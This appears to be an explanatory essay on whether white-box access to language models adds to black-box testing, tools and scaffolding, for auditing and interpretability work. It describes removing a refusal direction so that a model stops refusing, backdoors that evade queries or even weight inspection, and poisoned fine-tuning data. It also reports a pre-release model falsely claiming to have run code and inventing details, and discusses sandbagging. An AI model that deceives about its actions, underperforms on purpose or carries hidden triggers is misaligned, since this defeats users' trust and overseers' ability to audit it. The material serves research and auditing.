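# What white-box access to a language model adds beyond external tools and scaffolding

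## Access to a model's internals and the tools used around it

White-box access to a language model is the ability to read and change all the numbers inside it. Black-box access is the ability only to send the model inputs and read its outputs. The terms come from software testing and security, where a tester may or may not have a program's source code. The distinction matters because the companies that build the most capable language models mostly keep the internals private. Customers can still query such a model, connect it to a calculator or search engine, and have a second model read what it writes. Outsiders can learn and fix a good deal this way. Whether white-box access adds anything depends on the property in question and on how well the external method already works.

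### One prompt through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer's computation is easiest to follow as a running total to which each part of the network adds something, which is how *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks each token up in a table and gets back a list of numbers, its embedding, which in a large model is several thousand numbers long. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the list at "is" can take in what the model has computed at "France" and "capital". (Information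 only moves forward: a token never draws on the ones after it.) The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and detects patterns in the list that determine which further numbers it adds. Neither block overwrites the list:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The list of numbers at a given layer and token is an activation, and it changes with every prompt. The weights are the numbers in the tables and matrices that transform the input, and they stay fixed once training ends. A gradient measures how much a result, such as the score of the word "Paris", would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly.

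After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final token by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only candidates were "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. A user who reads "Paris" doesn't see the 12% for "Lyon" or anything that happened in the layers. The same loop generates the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer, one token at a time.

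### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes five kinds of access and lists the tests that each permits. Many of these tests are attacks, which search for an input that makes the model fail.

| Access | What the assessor can reach | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only queries, attacks developed on another model and carried over |
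| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as output probabilities, embeddings or some activations | All of the black-box tests, and attacks guided by the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run indirectly, with no way to copy the weights | Also attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the activations themselves, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | The same tests, and copying of the weights |
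| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Review of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

With de facto white-box access, an assessor sends a job to the developer's servers, the job runs on the real model, and only the results come back. This permits every test on the list above that full white-box access permits, so a case for examining internals is not necessarily a case for handing over the weights, though people often argue about the two as one. Designing such an interface is still an open problem. Casper and colleagues point out that some harmless-looking quantities, such as the product of weights and activations, may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They also argue more broadly that serious audits need more than queries, which is part of the debate about outside assessors.

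Later papers classify access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the raw chain of thought as black-box and fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the chain of thought under grey-box and custom fine-tuning outside the box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records around a model but none of the model's internals. The meaning of "grey-box access" therefore depends on whose definition is used. The chain of thought is the most important item to classify. It is text that the model emits, so a method that reads it works from outputs, even where a company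 shows that text to nobody outside.

### Reading the internals

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of understanding a network. A researcher can start with a concept and look for it inside the network, or divide the network into parts and work out what each part does.

Probing starts with a concept and looks for it in the model's activations. To test whether a model represents the mood of a sentence, a researcher runs it on positive and negative sentences, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier also works on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about mood. Ferrando and colleagues caution that a probe may have learned to do the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations, and that even an accurate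 probe does not show that the model uses the information.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into parts that researchers can study separately. Single neurons are poor units of study because most respond to several unrelated things, possibly because models store more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a longer list in which only a few entries are active. Its training penalises both the error in reconstructing the original activation and the total activity in the list. Researchers then describe each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues cite a measurement in which reconstruction errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and this method leaves that part undescribed.

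The logit lens is simpler and needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, as if that activation came from the last layer. With the prompt about France, it could show the layer at which "Paris" overtakes the other candidates.

Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of the input affected an output token by computing the gradient of that token's score with respect to each input embedding. A large gradient at "France" means a small change to its embedding would change the score of "Paris" a lot. Raw gradients are noisy, so some versions average them along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

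Activation verbalisers are the most recent of these methods. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) explains that they replace fixed labels and individual features with a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary language. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an adapter converts the activation at the last token of a text into a few "soft tokens", lists of numbers that a second model takes in as though they were words. The second model then writes out what they contain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reprints a prompt used in practice, which addresses the verbaliser as a meticulous AI researcher, inserts the activation at a marked place, and requests an explanation of two or three text snippets. The resulting descriptions are appealing because they are easy to read, but they can mislead, because the verbaliser has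 knowledge of its own and can write something plausible without drawing much on the activation.

### Changing the internals

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting a multiple of the "positive mood" direction made the generated text negative. In another experiment, researchers found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests. When they removed it from the output of every component, the model stopped refusing.

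Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, often a small number. It changes the weights, so its effects last beyond a single run. Casper and colleagues treat it as a way to look for dormant abilities, because a little further training can bring back knowledge that developers trained a model not to display. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their ordinary interfaces, so a customer can sometimes alter a model even when nobody outside the company may read its activations.

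Reading a model's activations and changing them support different conclusions. A probe shows that activations correlate with a label. If removing the direction the probe found changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal part. But Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for one that a researcher has disabled, which can make an important component look unimportant. Conclusions drawn from an altered model also still have to hold for the unaltered model that people use.

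### Tools and checks around the model

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical example with most of the usual parts, in which a financial firm runs an assistant with a document store, a history of each customer, and a tool for making transactions that must pass policy checks.

Such an assistant should use a calculator for compound interest. The model writes out the calculation, an ordinary program computes it, and the software adds the answer to the model's next input. In retrieval, a search program finds the relevant product sheet and adds it to the prompt. External memory keeps notes between sessions, so the customer's instructions from last month are available today. A verifier checks a result by an independent procedure, such as running tests on code or comparing a proposed payment with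 the customer's limit. The agent loop coordinates these components by calling the model, carrying out the action it requests, returning the result, and repeating until the task is finished. A text monitor is a second model or classifier that reads the exchange, including any written reasoning it can access, and flags trouble.

None of this requires access to the model's weights or activations, but it greatly affects what the system can do. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to know how the scaffolding is designed because the same model can perform significantly differently with different scaffolding.

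The invented case also shows the limits of outside evidence. The assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. If someone corrupted an entry in the document store, the firm can find it in its own records without opening the model. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning data, the firm can see the behaviour but cannot trace its cause, and only the provider can examine the weights and the training data.

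### Scoring a detector

Many comparisons between inside and outside methods concern detectors, which score each case for some property such as dishonesty. Suppose a detector gives three dishonest answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of a dishonest and an honest answer, the dishonest one scores higher in eleven (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

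AUROC describes the ranking as a whole, but using the detector requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, the detector catches two of the three dishonest answers and wrongly flags one of the four honest ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. At 0.65, it still catches two and flags no honest answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat a whole audit as a statistical test of this kind. The auditor's threshold corresponds to a false-positive or false-negative rate, and whoever wants to overturn the test's starting assumption bears the burden of proof, as with a legal presumption.

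Even when a probe scores well on tests, most of its flags can be false if the behavior it detects is rare. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat. At those rates, if a hundred out of a million conversations were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of the hundred but also raise about ten thousand false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

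### Measuring what internals add

The added value of white-box access is how much better the best method that uses a model's internals performs than the best method that does not, at equal effort. Effort includes labelled examples, computing time, expert hours and number of attempts. If a probe is trained on a thousand labelled examples, the text monitor it is compared with should have them too.

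In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of factual question to a trained verbaliser that received a model's activations, and to the same kind of model with only the original text. With Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged 0.64 correct. With Ministral-8B, the verbaliser averaged 0.61 and the text-only version 0.68. Access to the activations therefore gave no average advantage on these questions, which the verbaliser's scores alone would not have shown.

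Comparing against a weak baseline produces the same illusion. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection project by a group that researches open models, reports that black-box monitoring worked much better than the team had expected. A small judge model that read the text almost saturated one of two validation sets at the outset, which left white-box methods little room to improve on it. A comparison can also understate what internals add. Suppose a monitor catches 90 cases in 100 and a probe catches 80, including six that the monitor missed. If using both does not raise the false-positive rate, the probe adds six percentage points to the detection rate even though it does worse alone. The fair comparison is often between the outside method alone and the two together.

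A positive difference can mean several things. One is that the information is what Li and colleagues call "privileged", meaning that one can get it by inspecting internal states but not by prompting or other black-box means. This is hard to establish, because a failed search from outside is weak evidence that no search would succeed, and a better prompt may later refute the claim. Theory can sometimes help by limiting how large the difference could be.

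Access to internals may instead make it faster to find a fact that external testing could also find. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous sentence once in ten thousand tries. An assessor who can only sample needs about thirty thousand tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas one who can read output probabilities can compute the likelihood of that exact wording in a single pass. Casper and colleagues similarly note that some black-box attacks spend many queries estimating a gradient that white-box access provides directly. Savings like these can determine whether a short assessment includes a test, but they do not show that the fact was impossible to find without internals.

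The remaining claim is that access to internals lets someone verify a property, especially the absence of a fault. No finite set of queries can rule out a failure on some untried input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. But a model that has just read "I am a conservative" will almost certainly carry that fact in its activations, whether or not it goes on to flatter the user, so the test would rarely provide this evidence. Cen and Alur argue that black-box evidence is in fact more conclusive, because an auditor can indisputably attribute an output to the system. An interpretation of an activation is a hypothesis, and its reliability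 depends on how well the method has worked on models whose faults were already known.

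## What calculators, memory, search, verifiers and agent loops achieve from outside

Researchers measure what an external tool contributes by running the same model with and without it. The weights don't change, so the difference in score comes from the tool and the software that connects it to the model. Any method that uses a model's internals has to beat the score with the tool, and some of those scores are now close to perfect.

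### Calculators and code

A model can choose the right calculation and still get the wrong answer, because it predicts digits like any other tokens. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write a short Python program for each school word problem, and an ordinary interpreter ran the programs. Accuracy rose from 65.6% with written reasoning to 72.0%. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the problems, it rose from 23.1% to 61.2%. Larger numbers do not make a problem harder to set up, so most of that gain came from having the interpreter do the arithmetic.

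Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and code execution removes most of the rest. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. The interpreter therefore removed more than 90% of the model's errors. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the same test without code execution and 100% with it. Tools help much less where calculation is not the main difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields, search and code execution together raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 37.5% to 45.8%, removing about 13% of its errors.

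An interpreter also runs whatever program the model gives it. If the model treats a yearly interest rate as a monthly one, the interpreter returns a wrong answer even though its arithmetic is correct.

### How a model added 36 and 59

A calculator gives the answer to 36 + 59 but doesn't show how a model reaches it without one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network uses features that people can describe. For a given prompt, they then traced which features contributed to other features and to the output.

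Researchers found that the model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the result, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" feeding a feature for "a sum near 92". The other used only the final digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed something like an entry in an addition table, which favoured answers ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

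When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method schools teach: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from texts where people explain it, and learned to add by a separate process during training.

A calculator check would pass both the answer and the explanation, since carrying the one does give 95. A text monitor would also find nothing wrong. Someone who sees only outputs could collect the model's mistakes on thousands of sums and look for a pattern, but the obvious one, answers that are ten too low, does not distinguish the two methods. Forgetting to carry gives 85, and so does getting the last digit right but misjudging the size.

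The internal account has limits too. The stand-in network reproduces the model imperfectly, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding also concerns an answer produced without written steps. A model that writes out the steps first may really use the carried digit, because that digit is then part of the text it reads.

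### Memory and search

When a fact changes after training ends, a developer can put the new fact in an external store for retrieval or, with white-box access, edit it into the weights. A typical editing method locates the feed-forward matrices that supply the fact and computes a small change to them, so that the model completes a prompt such as "The British prime minister is" with a different name.

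*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could use new facts that had been edited into their weights. For example, after changing who the prime minister was, the researchers asked who the prime minister's spouse was. Edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but failed most of these multi-hop questions, which take at least two facts to answer. The researchers also tested a method that left the weights unchanged and kept the new facts in an external store. The model split each question into steps and gave a provisional answer to each. Software then retrieved the most similar fact from the store so that the model could revise any answer that conflicted with it. This method did much better than editing.

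Later work has cast doubt on the exact margin, though hardly on its direction. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (2025) found that clerical and procedural errors had corrupted up to 76% of the test's questions and answers, by one count. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) found that editing also works less well than earlier papers had reported. It traced many of their high scores to tests that fed the model the correct answer token by token, so that it only had to supply the next one. With ordinary question answering, success fell from a reported 96.8% to 38.5%. After a thousand edits in a row, the methods failed almost completely.

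For updating facts, then, a database and a search program work better than the method that needs white-box access. An external store also lets a developer see which fact the software retrieved and correct it without changing anything else. But the old fact remains in the weights, and the model can still repeat it when the search returns nothing useful. An external store is therefore not enough for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, even though it works for updates such as the name of the current prime minister.

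### Agent loops and the ARC-AGI-3 results

Memory matters even more when a model takes hundreds of actions in sequence. ARC-AGI-3, a general intelligence benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

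A harness is the scaffolding that a test puts around a model. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's new flagship, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and replaces a long history with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of how much the model reasons before acting:

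| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best result from each column. At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Better memory also lowered the cost of the best run, which was about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter and $26,000 in the Standard harness. In the Standard column, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this, but it may be because a model with no hidden reasoning has none to lose between turns.

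OpenAI had examined the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it does not give separate figures for the two settings. But ARC Prize's runs with Astra show the same effect on games that are not public.

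Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses, though many reports of Astra's launch compared them directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and notes that its own coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, and the remaining 37 points came from the change of harness.

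All of this is possible without reading activations, because any customer can turn on both settings through OpenAI's ordinary interface. But customers cannot read the reasoning that the interface preserves, and neither could ARC Prize, which calls it opaque. An outside assessor can therefore bring out nearly all of Astra's ability at these games while seeing only part of the text that produced it. OpenAI describes the hidden part as reasoning messages, so reading it would require the company's permission but not the weights.

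ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In one maze game, the model built a navigation program, added rules for combat and for patrols that move, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the board. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

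### Proof checkers

The outcome of a game is clear when it ends, but in mathematical research a mistake in a long proof can go unnoticed for years. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If any step does not follow, the program fails to compile. A writer can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but anyone can find the gap by searching for the word.

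OpenAI has used Lean for two large releases of proofs by its models. In August 2026 it published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had Lean proofs with no "sorry". On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a complete formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which leaves more than 200 without one. OpenAI acknowledged that unformalised results could contain errors.

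OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, within a day of releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is with the part that nobody has checked in Lean. Lean catches sign errors, provided that the faulty step is in the formal proof.

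Even a complete formal proof may not prove the original problem, because Lean checks only the formal statement it is given. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, says that grades on a test that uses Lean are reliable so long as the problem statements are formalised correctly. AI had written 18 of the 68 formal statements in that test, and Epoch AI warned that errors might remain. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

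The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the written proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. The model returned a proof that compiled, but it used the correct factorisation. Anyone who took the successful check as confirming the written argument would have accepted a false proof.

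They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, published in September with a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

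Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem stands, but the paper still needs referees. The critics also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will halt. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one file of code. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes to make that comparison easier by having each lemma and step of a detailed written proof correspond to a named part of the formal one.

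The gap resembles the one in the addition study. In both cases an external check confirms the result, but the accompanying explanation describes a different route to it. A careful reader can compare the two routes for a proof because both are written down, whereas in the addition study, one of the routes to the answer for 36 + 59 was in the model's activations.

### Correction without outside feedback

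Having a model check its own work requires no external tool, but it can lower accuracy. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to school word problems without being told which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, because the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some earlier papers had reported improvements, but they relied on outside feedback, using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

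Models that write long chains of thought are better at correcting their own mistakes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its R1 models began to go back over their own steps during training that rewarded correct final answers. The models learned this habit from a verifier in training, but they don't need one when answering users. Models without such training may also have the ability but not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui inserted errors into the outputs of 14 open models that had not been trained this way. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors that they could correct when the same error appeared in somebody else's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, a remedy found without looking inside the models, reduced these failures by 89.3%.

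Models are still unreliable at checking their own work on problems at the limit of their ability. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. After that review, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts had found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about. Infobae reports that outside experts also found the significant error behind October's three withdrawals.

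### What tools leave untouched

A tool has no effect if the model never calls it. Before OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the AI research group Transluce tested a version that could not run code. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues report that it often claimed to have run programs anyway, and made up details when users questioned it. The software's log is enough to expose such a claim, but it does not explain why the model made it.

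The model may also call a tool and disregard the result. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered facts in retrieved documents and found that models adopted the false version more than 60% of the time, even where they had answered correctly without the document. They did so less often when the altered value was further from the truth. This tendency can help a model reject errors, but it could also make the model reject a correct document if the facts had changed a great deal since training. Output probabilities partly predicted the outcome, since models with less confidence in their first answer were more likely to adopt the document's version. In some systems, a developer can keep the model from disregarding a calculator's result by having the software copy the figure directly into the finished document.

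Programs can't check the results of many tasks. Lean can't check whether a paper is readable, for example, and one mathematician who looked at the October manuscripts told *Scientific American* that some were "AI slop" he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem, in 1,147 pages. The company is keeping the proof private while a committee of five physicists checks it, according to the *Hindustan Times*. Even a committee may not reach a definite answer about legal advice or which research to fund.

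Tools also cannot establish that a model is doing its best. If a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, the interpreter still runs its poor program and the proof checker still rejects its faulty proof, just as they would for a model that could do no better. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 13.3% on the public games, far below its ability, because of the harness. OpenAI discovered this when changing the settings raised the score, but a sandbagging model could keep underperforming under any settings.

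## What theory says about judging a model from its inputs and outputs

A black-box test shows what a model did on the inputs that somebody tried, and probability theory limits what this implies about the rest. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. One random test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

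1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of revealing a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million tests.

If n tests produce no failures, the same formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. It is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail 3 times in 100,000, which would be 300 failures a day for a service that answers ten million requests a day. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows more generally that finding a failure of probability ε with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests. At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(20), or about 3.

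### When use differs from testing

The 3/n bound holds only if the inputs a model receives in use resemble the test inputs. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone who lives where it snows all the time.

To measure the damage, he compares two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one of them is harmful. Triggers make up a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in use. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m tests hits a trigger. The two models then produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart. In the worst case, any estimate of the harm in use will be wrong on average by at least

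(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where L is the extra harm on a trigger input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose triggers are one in a million test inputs but half of all inputs in use, and L is 1. After 100,000 tests, the error is still at least 11 percentage points.

Testers can choose each input based on earlier answers instead of drawing inputs at random. Srivastava therefore also considers triggers that a hash function scatters so evenly that earlier answers don't help a tester find one. Each new query still hits a trigger with probability only ε. But this scattering makes triggers just as rare in use, on average, so the error he can guarantee falls below ε/4. Triggers can be common in use and still hidden from such a tester only if someone holds a secret that generates them.

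Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for testers who can read the model's internals through a probe, but the comparison is uneven because those testers also get inputs from actual use. His formula gives about 39,000 such inputs as enough to estimate the harm within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with a perfect probe, though fewer might be enough. The inequality behind that formula gives about 740 for a tester who only scores the model's outputs on the same kind of inputs. The advantage in this comparison comes from the deployment data and would be available without the probe.

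Even unlimited data from one setting may not determine what a system will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that has learned exactly how often two treatments succeed in its usual patients, which is 40% of the time for treatment A and 60% for treatment B. Doctors then want to use the system for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the observations so far. Under the first, A would succeed in 20% of the new patients and B in 80%. Under the second, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. The system would prescribe B if it had the first model and A if it had the second, but its past behaviour does not show which one it has.

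Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which the record does rule out a choice. Loosely, the new circumstance must have been common enough in the old data. They assume a competent system that has correctly learned the effects of its own decisions, which makes the observer's task easier. Their observer only watches, whereas a black-box tester who thinks of the second drug can describe such a patient and see what the system prescribes. The problem remains for circumstances that nobody thinks of, or that a written description doesn't reproduce well enough.

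### A backdoor that queries cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could build in a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn which small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval.

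The first construction uses digital signatures, which people already use to prove who sent a message. The signer has a secret key that produces a valid signature for any message. A public key lets everyone else check a signature but gives them no practical way to produce one. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker approves the loan. Otherwise, the original model decides.

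Random testing has almost no chance of finding this backdoor. If a signature is 256 bits long and each message has one valid signature, a guess succeeds with probability 2^−256, or about one in 10^77. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, so the result does not rule out trying every possible signature, which would take longer than the age of the universe. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

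Someone with the weights may be able to detect this backdoor, because the network contains a signature checker that would serve no purpose in a model without the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the checker. White-box access is necessary in this case, since no practical set of queries could reveal the backdoor.

Even with the weights, nobody without the secret key can find an input that activates the backdoor, so an inspector could discover the checker but could not demonstrate the fraud by triggering the backdoor. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network with one additional layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. An inspector who has located the checker could presumably still remove it by hand.

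### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some simple kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. One example has a single hidden layer. An honest trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer uses the same data and training procedure but draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding that direction to an input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the decision.

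Telling these weights from honestly produced ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use those lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which searches for a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which the data vary unusually much.

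These proofs require the random layer to stay random, but developers of language models train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. The backdoor can also give less of an advantage than it appears to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that work even better. Their own construction also needs a frozen random first layer, but it covers deeper networks and makes the honest and backdoored weights so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, using a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

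So white-box access can be necessary but not sufficient. The existence proofs rule out a general guarantee, because an efficient procedure that certified every honest network of this kind as free of such inputs could not certify a backdoored one, and would therefore detect the backdoor. The proofs do not imply that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial language model, or that ordinary faults are equally well hidden.

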